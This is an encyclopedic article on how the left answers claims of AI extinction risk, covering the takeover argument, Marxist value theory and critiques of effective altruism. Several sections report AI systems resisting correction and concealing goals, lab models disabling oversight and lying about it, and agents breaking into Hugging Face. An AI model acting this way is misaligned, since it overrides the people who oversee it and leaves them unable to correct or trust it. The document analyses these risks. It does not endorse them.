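# Left and socialist responses to AI existential risk

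## The extinction claim and the parts of the left that answer it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's power to decide its own future. The worry is nearly as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and adds that recent advances have revived it. Several prominent computer scientists and the heads of some companies that build AI systems now take the risk seriously, and in 2023 many of them signed a statement that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war.

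The left has no common response to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Some socialists and scholars see this claim as a sales pitch, or as a diversion from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. Others see it as one more reason to take decisions about AI away from private owners.

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system behaves in ways that conflict with those aims. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two ways this could happen. People can cede control passively, for instance by handing over one decision after another until they depend on the machines,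 or AI systems can actively undermine the measures that restrain them. The argument that AI could cause human extinction mostly concerns the active route.

### The argument, step by step

The argument requires that engineers can build a machine that far surpasses the human brain. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argues that this ought to be possible because evolution produced the brain by a crude local search, and it would be odd if that search had found the best possible design. When such a machine might arrive is much less certain. Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie with AI safety, thinks the ability to do AI research matters more than most skills, because systems that could do it as well as people might speed up the development of their own successors. A reader who believes that intelligence can only be biological will reject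 this premise. For those who accept it, the argument has four more steps.

1. Training produces goals that nobody fully specifies. Developers do not write out a system's behavior line by line. They adjust the system over a great many trials toward outputs that score well, and the score only stands in for what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing: in one experiment, systems that received feedback on their answers grew more persuasive to the people who graded them, yet got no more of the answers right. Sometimes the system draws the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

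2. A capable system has reasons to resist correction. This need not involve fear or a will to live. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps the same goal and gathers resources, so a system that plans well will tend to protect those things whatever it is for. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. It could also make concealment useful, since a system that reveals a conflict with its developers too early invites them to change it.

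3. Competition pushes firms to deploy anyway. Developers can limit the damage a system might do by keeping it off the internet, say, or away from payment systems and power grids. But such limits cost money and time, and a firm that expects a lasting advantage from being early has a motive to loosen them.

4. People can then lose control for good. A system with access to cloud computing might copy itself to other machines, and one that could also fend off attempts to stop it would be very hard to contain. It would not need robots, Häggström points out, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Extinction is the far end of this step: people might be in the way of the system's goal, or be using resources that would serve it.

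The second step has drawn the most philosophical criticism. One objection, which Häggström takes from the philosophers Müller and Cannon, is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make more paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal) is wrong. He answers that they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know what people think is wrong without having any goal that depends on it. His answer shows that a brilliant machine with terrible aims is possible, but the argument relies on experiments for the further claim that ordinary training would produce one.

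The third step is a claim about how firms behave under competition, so it requires no theory of machine motives. Socialists have long made claims of this sort. The computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) also write, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, that market forces favor capability over restraint because profit depends more on capability.

### What happened in 2026

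Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, advanced quickly during the year. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in computer-checked proofs certified the proof a day later. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

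Loss of control would take more than skill at mathematics. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems fell well short. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) still lost track of long jobs and could not reliably copy themselves.

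That summer, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that the three conditions had now met in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel put part of the blame on neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. (Yoshua Bengio chaired the February review and co-chairs the panel, so these are not two wholly independent opinions.)

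The most worried reading of the incident comes from Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he holds that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. By his own account, though, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim at a full takeover, and those are large differences. The incident is good evidence that training can yield unintended goals and that agents will break rules to pursue them, but people stopped it, and it leaves the argument's fourth step unproven. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, rates the evidence for such scenarios as "weak plausibility", and treats even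 that as grounds for continued monitoring.

No one can derive a probability of extinction from this record, and the well-known estimates cover different outcomes and assume different conditions. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century at 5 percent, assuming superintelligence arrives. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts the risk at 10 percent within 30 years, assuming governments do not regulate AI strongly. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, dismisses the danger. These are all personal judgments, and people usually leave out the conditions when they argue about them in public.

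### Two research communities

When the left took up this argument, researchers who study what can go wrong with AI were already working in two camps. AI ethics deals mainly with systems in use now, and with fairness, accountability and who is harmed by mistakes. AI safety deals mainly with keeping control of systems more capable than today's. If a hiring program kept turning down qualified women, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would ask about the history of discrimination in the data and whose interests the objective serves.

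AI ethics and AI safety also come from different intellectual traditions. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of science. They trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on superintelligence, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most measurable good. Left-wing academics are more likely to have been trained in the tradition behind AI ethics, which probably explains some of their suspicion of AI safety.

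Roytburg and Miller also measured the gap by mapping who wrote with whom on the 6,442 papers from either field that they found in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between fields. The fields may be less separate than this implies, because the study sorted papers by keywords, and by that test about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. Still, the divide in who works with whom is fairly stark.

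### Who the left is

Five groups on the left have answered the extinction argument, and plenty of people belong to more than one.

Socialist parties and magazines are the most obvious parts of the left to answer the extinction claim, and they disagree with one another and even internally. In September 2026 the American socialist magazine Jacobin published two essays a week apart. Leigh Phillips wrote the first, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), whose title is a fair summary. The second, Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), turns attention from a future catastrophe to damage under way. Smaller organizations also felt they had to respond. Wittekindt's *Is AI going to kill us all?* (2026) took up the question for the Revolutionary Communist International. Smith's *In the crosshairs of AI*, in the Fourth International's magazine International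 Viewpoint, did so through interviews with two tech workers.

Labor unions start with jobs, pay and monitoring because their members encounter AI at work as a tool of management. Progressive politicians have to turn opinions into bills. The best known is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and the House Democrats Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari have taken similar positions.

Critical scholars of technology study who designs a system and who profits from it. They include Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* attacks industry hype, and the legal scholars around the LPE (Law and Political Economy) Project. According to the LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse*, the danger to jobs comes less from automation than from a financial bubble and from employers who use the threat of replacement to get harder work for lower pay. Decolonial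 writers see the AI industry as a continuation of empire, in which rich countries and their companies draw labor, land and data from poorer ones. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* brought this use of the word "empire" to general readers. Bishop (2025) reviewed it together with *The AI Con* in *AI will kill us/save us*.

### Four questions that people run together

These groups often talk past one another because they are answering four questions: whether anyone can build such systems, whether the systems would be dangerous, who gains from saying so, and what should be done. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all of them.

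Whether anyone can build superintelligence is a technical question, and people who doubt it can still call AI dangerous, for very different reasons from those who expect it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects skeptical statements from left-wing writers, including the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, who describes AI as "just a word guessing program". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in November 2026 that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming". She sees the risk in the "technofascists" who control the software. Marcetic's essay also treats AI's weakness as a danger, because exaggerated claims about its abilities have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready.

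The left is used to asking who gains from a claim, and many on the left ask this about extinction warnings. They call the warnings "criti-hype", a term the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps its sellers. A company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising it as very powerful. That is a good reason to check the claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false, because sellers sometimes profit from true statements. Opponents of regulation can have a financial interest too. New Humanist notes that Peter Thiel, an early voice against regulating AI out of fear, has invested in OpenAI and the data company Palantir.

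A person's view of the risk also doesn't fully determine which policies they support. Sanders wants a national moratorium on building new data centers, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and in September 2026 he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still support the moratorium because of electricity bills.

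A reply to Meta shows that a critic can accept a company's warning about AI and still object that it leaves the company free to carry on. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed. But he pointed out that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down or asked any government to make it do so, and that an actual halt would take power away from the industry's leaders. Fithian called for an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a deal with China to make the stop international.

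## Marxist accounts of machines, from 1858 to large language models

Socialists who write about AI often begin with Karl Marx's writing on looms and spinning machines. Marx held that machines create no value, and that they dominate workers only because employers own them. Some of his readers conclude that AI can have no power of its own either. Marx could be right about looms even if this conclusion about AI is wrong.

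### Machinery as past labor

In 1857 and 1858 Marx wrote early drafts of his economic theory in a set of notebooks, the Grundrisse. Readers have called the pages on machinery the "Fragment on Machines" since the early 1960s, according to *General Intellect*, an entry in the philosophy journal Krisis.

Marx's *The Fragment on Machines* (1858) contrasts the hand tool, which depends on the worker's strength and skill, with the factory machine, which has its own. The worker feeds the machine, watches it and guards against stoppages. Marx called such equipment fixed capital because it wears out slowly over years of production, while raw material passes through once. He also called it objectified labor, meaning past human work in material form. A loom, for example, contains the work of the people who built it and of those who had earlier worked out the mechanics.

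The employer owns the past work that went into a machine and uses it to direct present work, which is why Marx described machinery as a power that rules the worker. He wrote that machinery would stay useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would stay useful if it stopped being money. In his account, machinery makes workers dependent because they work with it as wage workers. Socialist arguments about who should own AI still rely on this distinction between machinery and its use as capital.

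Near the end of the Fragment, Marx used the phrase "general intellect" for the shared knowledge that production comes to depend on. He called locomotives, telegraphs and spinning machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". Firms get much of this knowledge free of charge. As it grows, output depends less on hours of work and more on science, yet capitalism still measures wealth by hours of work. Marx thought that once direct labor stopped being the main source of wealth, production for exchange would break down, and society could cut necessary work to a minimum and leave people free time to develop themselves. For this to happen, he thought, workers would first have to take control of their own surplus labor.

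These pages appeal to people who write about language models because companies train the models on enormous amounts of human writing. In PESA Agora's *Fragment on the Machines*, a pastiche in Marx's voice, Marx complains that a few corporations have shut the general intellect inside their code and servers.

Scholars disagree about how much to infer from the phrase "general intellect." *Marx against Marx* argues that the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital, that the phrase appears nowhere else in Marx, and that the Fragment doesn't fit with the rest of his thought. Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, treats the Fragment as a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*. Marx did describe an economy that runs on shared knowledge held in privately owned machines, and language models fit that description well, but it is a stretch to say that he foresaw them.

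### Why a machine passes on value but creates none

Marx gave the argument its settled form in *Capital Volume One* (1867), where he wrote that machinery "creates no new value, but yields up its own value to the product". By value he meant the labor time that society needs to produce a thing, not the thing's usefulness. By his figures, workers at spinning machines needed 150 hours of labor to turn 366 pounds of cotton into yarn, which would have taken 27,000 hours on a spinning wheel. The machines made yarn far more plentiful, but each pound was worth far less because so little labor now went into it.

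On Marx's account, a machine that took 1,000 hours of labor to build and lasts 1,000 days adds one hour of value to each day's output. By the time it wears out, it has passed on only those 1,000 hours, however much it produced.

In an earlier chapter of *Capital Volume One*, Marx argues that workers add new value, while machines and materials, such as spindles and cotton, only pass on the value they already have. The employer pays for what the worker needs to live. If a day's food, clothing and shelter take four hours of social labor to produce, and the worker works eight hours, the employer gets eight hours of new value for the price of four. The extra four are surplus value, the value workers produce beyond their wages, and for Marx all profit comes from it. A machine yields no surplus value because its seller charges for all the labor in it.

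The claim that capital creates value by itself goes back at least to the economist Lauderdale, whom Marx attacked for it in the Fragment. Marx borrowed the radical writer Thomas Hodgskin's joke that the person who builds a road may share in the profits of the person who uses it, but the road cannot.

One reason employers buy machines is competition. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* points to the advantage over rivals that firms seek in labor-saving technology, which shrinks as more capital flows into the same business. Another reason is that machines cheapen the goods workers live on, so a smaller part of the working day covers their wages and a larger part goes to the employer. Employers also compare the price of a machine with the wages it saves, regardless of how many hours of work it saves. Marx mentions an American stone-breaking machine that English employers ignored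 because the men who broke stones by hand earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. If he was right, cheap labor should slow the spread of AI as well.

A skeptic may say that Marx built his conclusion into his definition, since machines add no value if value is human labor time. The skeptic may add that an ox, like a worker, does more work than it takes to grow its food. A Marxist can reply that value is a relation between people who trade the products of their work, and that oxen and looms don't sell their ability to work or bargain over its price. This reply is coherent, but it makes the theory an account of a kind of society more than of machines.

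Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) defends Marx's theory of value against people on the left who think it held only when machines were unintelligent. It argues that mainstream economics credits capital with part of the output because this justifies the share that owners take. That may be so, but a theory can be convenient for its supporters and still be true, whether it is Marx's or the mainstream one.

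### The rate of profit, and what full automation would do to it

Marx measured the rate of profit as s/(c+v), where s is surplus value, c is spending on machinery and materials, and v is spending on wages. The table below compares three economies that each invest 100.

| | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some machinery | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Much more machinery | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
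| Full automation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the first two rows, each worker produces surplus value equal to their wages. The rate of profit still falls to a quarter of what it was, because the same investment now employs a quarter as many workers.

Marx knew this was too simple. He noted in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* that machinery raises the surplus value an employer gets for each unit of wages but reduces the number of workers who produce it. The first effect can offset the second only up to a limit. The workers in the second row add 10 of new value in total, and 5 of that covers their wages. Even if their wages fell to zero, surplus value would be at most 10 and the rate of profit at most 10/95, or about 10.5 percent.

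Cheaper machinery would help more. If the price of the same machinery and materials fell from 95 to 20, the rate would be 5/25, or 20 percent again. Marx observed that machines lose value once other machines make them. So his formula doesn't guarantee a falling rate of profit, and the outcome depends on whether firms add equipment faster than it gets cheaper.

In *Vectors for Workers*, a prize lecture in London, the Venice-based philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) describes a cycle in which firms first replace workers with AI, then need people for new kinds of work, and finally saturate the market so that profits fall again. He also reports a dispute among Marxists over whether automation is the main cause of unemployment. Aaron Benanav and others blame decades of low profits and weak investment. Matthew Cole replied in 2025 that they had replaced technological determinism with economic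 determinism and neglected class struggle.

The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case, in which there are no workers, so there is no surplus value and therefore no profit. Ernest Mandel, a Marxist economist whom Pasquinelli quotes, called this the "absolute inner limit" of capitalism. The limit applies to the economy as a whole. A single firm could automate everything and still make large profits from surplus value produced elsewhere, for instance by charging other firms for a technology that only it controls.

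According to Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), capitalists imagine that increasingly powerful machines will be a far greater source of profit than people. On Marx's theory they are wrong, and replacing people with machines would destroy profit. That may be little comfort, because the automated factories would still produce goods, and someone who owned automated farms, mines and weapons would have little need for profit or customers. The theory predicts that production for exchange would end, but not who would control the machines afterwards, or whether anyone could.

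### AI as the automation of the division of labor

Pasquinelli's book *The Eye of the Master* (2023), whose argument he restated in the London lecture, is about where machines come from and builds on a remark in the Fragment. Marx thought that invention usually happens when employers divide a job into simpler and simpler motions until a mechanism can take them over, and that it seldom starts with a scientific law later applied in a factory. Pasquinelli calls this the labor theory of automation and traces it back through the English mathematician Charles Babbage to Adam Smith.

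Babbage is the best case for the view that the same analysis of a job can guide both the design of a machine and the setting of wages. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had applied Adam Smith's principle of the division of labour to arithmetic by splitting the hand calculation of logarithm tables among many people. Babbage tried to build de Prony's procedure into the Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer. He also saw that an employer who divides a job can pay for exactly the skill that each step requires, instead of paying an expert to do even the easy parts.

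Pasquinelli finds the same pattern in modern AI. Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early artificial neural network in the 1950s, had trained as a psychologist, and on Pasquinelli's account he took its mathematics from psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities. Pieceworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform did much of the work of assembling ImageNet, an image collection central to the development of deep learning. But Pasquinelli also sees a difference between AI and earlier machines. An industrial machine embodies one way of dividing up one kind of work, while a large AI model finds patterns in the recorded work of a great many people and can imitate many different tasks. He therefore calls machine learning "the automation of automation". Software now does much of the studying that managers once did when they observed workers' movements in order to mechanize them.

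This account is persuasive as history, and it explains why so much poorly paid human work goes into systems that companies sell as autonomous. It is less helpful for understanding what such systems can later do, because a model that starts from records of past work may still contribute to something nobody has done before.

Pasquinelli extended the account to the economics of language models in the 2025 lecture. These models split text into short fragments called tokens, and companies charge by the token, so he treats the token as the price of a tiny piece of work. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that locates it in relation to other tokens. He proposes the name "vector capital" for collective knowledge in this form, and thinks that AI companies make their money largely from rent on their control of it. He remarks that employees who have to buy tokens for their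 work are paying to automate part of their own jobs.

He also thinks the industry has entered a decline. His main technical evidence is model collapse, the loss of quality when developers train models on text from earlier models. He takes this to show that automation continually needs new material from living people, and concludes that it "is never autonomous". The finding about training data is sound, within limits. But he also claimed that model collapse was making it increasingly hard for language models to produce consistent output, and the rapid advances of 2026 count heavily against that.

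### Inhuman Power and the idea of capital without people

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, in *Inhuman Power* (2019), reached a much darker view from the same tradition. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, they criticize two habits on the left. Some writers "minimize" AI by pointing to the people who still work behind the scenes, as Astra Taylor did in the 2018 essay *The Automation Charade*. Others "maximize" it, expecting to take automation over from capitalism and use it to free everyone from work, as in Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues agree with the first group that bosses use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but they think that this group underrates the technology. They think the second group is far too confident that a technology designed for capital will serve anyone else.

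The three writers themselves propose thinking of AI as infrastructure, like railways or electricity. At that stage, firms would take AI for granted rather than choose it, and a few large companies would own it. The writers take no reassurance from the system's hidden workers, who are helping to build something meant to run without workers. Data scientists and the pieceworkers who clean the data may both be working themselves out of a job. The writers say the purpose is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour".

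The third chapter considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human being's, and reopens the question of value. Kjøsen had earlier held the orthodox position, and Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* cites his paper *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?* for the view that even sophisticated robots are dead labor. He later argued that an AGI might create value after all. Employers buy labor power from workers, which is a general ability to do whatever work comes up, and an AGI, unlike a loom, would have that ability. If an AGI also had to sell its work to pay for its upkeep, it would be hard to distinguish it from a wage worker in Marx's theory, except by its being a machine.

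The book tries to weaken that last objection by using research on animals and machine learning to question Marx's assumption that humans are unique. For example, it cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a challenge to the idea that only humans are creative. An orthodox Marxist could accept all of this and still hold that a machine someone owns is equipment, however clever it is. Whether AGIs could legally own themselves and sign contracts would then matter a good deal, and no theory of intelligence can settle that question.

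Whether AGIs create value affects what full automation would mean. If they don't, the rate of profit goes to zero and capitalism ends, though people may not survive to see it. If they do, that limit no longer applies, because the machines would be workers as well as equipment and capital could go on growing without people. Humanity would then be, in the book's words, "outdated hardware". According to the publisher's summary, reprinted in Agenda Bookshop's listing for *Inhuman Power*, only communist revolution can prevent either this or a future of modified humans who work for wages forever.

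Dyer-Witheford was more measured in a 2019 interview, DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*. He agreed that companies were overselling AI and called human-level systems "very much the stuff of science fiction", but warned that skepticism about current products might be a poor guide to the long run. He said many on the left hoped that AI would free people from capital, but that capital could instead become "free from the human". He and his co-authors did not agree on a remedy. Some of them were interested in a communist form of transhumanism (altering human beings through technology), while he leaned toward an end to economic growth and less reliance on AI. They all doubted that AI plus a universal basic income would be enough, because people who lived on such an income would have no power over the companies that paid for it.

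### Whether a machine without agency can be dangerous

A recent example of the opposite view is Demarty's *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing* (2025), published in the British communist paper Weekly Worker. Demarty, who works in software, calls talk of superintelligence "a little silly" and declines to discuss it in any depth. He thinks the excitement comes less from the technology than from investors' need for somewhere to put their money. He ends by arguing that technology no more throws people out of work than a sword kills them, so people should ask less about what AI will do and more about "who is really doing it".

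This is excellent advice about layoffs, because a company that replaces its staff with software has made a decision and should answer for it. Neither Demarty nor Pasquinelli goes on to argue that machines cannot threaten humanity because they have no agency of their own. A reader could easily draw that conclusion from their work, but it does not follow.

"Agency" can mean several things here. A machine may have no agency in the sense that nobody can hold it morally responsible. It may have none in the economic sense, because it creates no value. Neither of these facts limits the damage it can do. A virus has no responsibilities and creates no value, and it can kill millions of people. What matters for loss of control is whether a system can pursue a goal by means that nobody chose for it, and whether people can stop it. Marx's theory of value has no bearing on that. Engineers have to find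 out by testing systems and watching what they do. (The argument that language models understand nothing is at least about their abilities, but it too needs that kind of evidence.)

The sword is a poor comparison because a sword doesn't look for ways around obstacles, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Asking who was really doing it leads to OpenAI, which is the right answer for deciding who should pay, but that answer would not have helped anyone at Hugging Face get the agents out.

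Pasquinelli's point about dependence is a stronger basis for doubt. AI systems need chips, electricity, repairs and fresh data, and at present people provide all of these. A system that wiped out its suppliers would soon stop running, a constraint that stories about sudden takeovers tend to overlook. But this would restrain only a system that planned far enough ahead to protect its supplies, and plenty of things destroy what they depend on. A system might also keep people working for it by paying or deceiving them, which would count as a loss of control even if everyone survived. AI's dependence on people can also shrink, and *Inhuman Power* treats reducing it as the purpose of the whole industry.

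Marx's account of capital offers Marxists a better answer. Capital is money that people invest to make more money, which they then invest again, and owners who stop lose out to competitors. It has no mind, but Marx called it an "automatic subject" because it behaves as if it had a purpose, even though nobody has to intend the result. He thought this process governed the lives of millions of people, including the owners. Someone who believes that can hardly argue that something needs a will of its own to dominate people. The claim that an AI system could pursue a badly chosen goal at people's expense should therefore be familiar to Marxists.

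On this view, capital drives the development of AI. Firms build the systems, train them toward profitable behavior and release them early because their rivals will if they don't. Executives' personal beliefs matter less than one might think. Cosmonaut's *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023) observes that the leaders of AI companies hold varying ideologies, but that the same drive to transform production underlies them all. This closely fits the competitive step in the extinction argument, and it explains why an executive's sincere warning may not change what the company does.

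The same reasoning implies a danger that doesn't depend on machines rebelling. Workers have power in capitalist societies because owners need them. They can strike, and a general strike can bring down a government. If AI did nearly all the work, including that of soldiers and police officers, workers would lose that power and might be unable to regain it. Humanity would survive, but if most people permanently lost their say over its future, that would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Mason rejects communism but shares the worry. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, he expects the owners of digital technology to have more power than any dictator of the past 200 years long before a machine can out-think people.

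This answer is much better than the denial, and some Marxists also accept the extinction argument. The answer's weak point is its remedy, public ownership. Marx's distinction between the machine and its owner works for a loom, which does the same thing whoever owns it. Public ownership of AI could remove the competitive pressure to release systems early, which would be a large gain, but it would not solve the problem of giving a system the right goals. A workers' state that trained a model by the usual methods could get the same unintended behavior as a private company, and a state in a military race might face the same pressure to hurry.

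Demarty's own proposals run into this difficulty. He believes that a socialist economy could not plan production without AI systems, and he wants to make them accountable to the public by publishing their source code and training data. But earlier in the essay he explains that such systems are hard to follow because other software produced them and nobody wrote them for people to understand. Publication would show citizens how their planning system was made, but they would still need a way to find out what it had learned to do.

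## Left critiques of effective altruism and its turn to AI, 2015 to 2024

Much of the early research on how to keep advanced AI under human control relied on money from effective altruists. Their movement first focused on malaria and intestinal worms, but within about ten years many of its members had decided that preventing human extinction mattered more, and they worried most about AI.

Critics on the left already disliked effective altruism, and its interest in AI gave them more to criticize. They object that charity leaves an unjust economic system in place, that the movement's calculations let the interests of possible future people outweigh those of people alive now, and that a few billionaires decide what it works on. Critics often make these objections together, but each needs its own reply, and none is directly about whether AI is dangerous.

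### From mosquito nets to AI

Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2015) reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. Her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, explains how he compares good deeds. He measures them in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year of life in full health. By his figures, curing a blind 20-year-old is worth 30 of these years, and giving antiretroviral drugs to a 40-year-old with AIDS is worth 6.5.

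MacAskill also asks what would have happened anyway. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but whoever took the job instead would have saved most of them. At $3,400 per life, a financier who gave a mosquito-net charity $50,000 a year for 40 years would save around 580 people who would otherwise have died.

This method gives lives equal weight wherever they are lived, and it is easily extended to give them equal weight whenever they are lived. Some wealthy people in technology adopted the extended view early. According to a report that Srinivasan cites, talk of extinction dominated much of a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters. She names Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, as major donors to research on such risks. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by the movement's career-advice charity, 80,000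 Hours, argues that survival should come first because a civilization that survives can still solve its other problems.

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It grew out of a collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start a center at Berkeley for research on AI that stays under human control. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its director joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found a center at Georgetown University that studies the security implications of new technology.

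AI never received all of effective altruism's money. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) puts annual funding for all causes from groups affiliated with the movement at more than $400 million, and a great deal of that still went to global health. But AI had changed the movement's reputation. The summary of *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022), a New Yorker profile of MacAskill, describes a movement that set out to help the global poor and whose followers "now fret about runaway A.I."

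### What a tiny cut in the risk is worth

The philosophy behind the change is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. The calculation that has drawn the most fire comes from a 2013 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century:

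10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Now suppose that someone reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million:

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

By Bostrom's estimate, a reduction in existential risk too small for anyone to notice is worth as much as saving 100 million people. He called the estimate conservative because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers.

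With those included, he got 10^52 lives. Srinivasan repeats the claim that, even if that number has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people. These figures actually give a multiple of 10^21, which is ten billion times larger. The slip doesn't change the argument's conclusion, and that is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument, because a calculation that gives the same answer with ten zeros more or fewer is not much of a guide.

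Critics can dispute every number in the multiplication. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives depends on humanity lasting ten million centuries once the present danger has passed. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from Bostrom's passage and sets out to show how such estimates become inflated. One obvious way is by ignoring later dangers. If the chance of extinction in each later century is 1 percent, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries more. At a billion lives per century, that is 10^11 lives, so the same cut in the risk is worth 1,000 lives, not 100 million. Bostrom's answer requires the risk in each later century to be about one in ten million. People who use his figure and also think this century is very dangerous must believe that later ones will be extraordinarily safe.

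The 10^-8 is even harder to defend. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk or even be sure of its direction, since a grant meant to make AI safer may also help a company build dangerous systems sooner. People inside and outside the movement have said this about the grant to OpenAI. Srinivasan adds that people can easily get the answer they want from a model with such uncertain inputs, and that technology executives would naturally like to believe their work has "overwhelming humanitarian significance".

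The calculation also counts a person who is never born as a loss equal to a person who dies. Many people reject this moral premise on the ground that someone who never exists has lost nothing.

If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, cutting the risk by 10^-8 would save 80 lives in expectation. Mosquito nets, at $3,400 a life, would save as many for $272,000. But a project that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million people in expectation, and saving that many with nets would cost about $27 billion. Concern for the living can therefore justify spending money on AI risk if the spending makes an appreciable difference, but it can't justify the claim that any difference, however slight, outweighs everything else.

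Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, developed the political objection in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, published in the socialist magazine Current Affairs in 2021. The article quoted Bostrom, who had called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It also quoted Nick Beckstead, a philosopher in the movement whose doctoral thesis argued that saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries produce and invent more. Torres feared that people who reasoned like this would care little about a climate disaster that killed millions of poor people but left the species intact.

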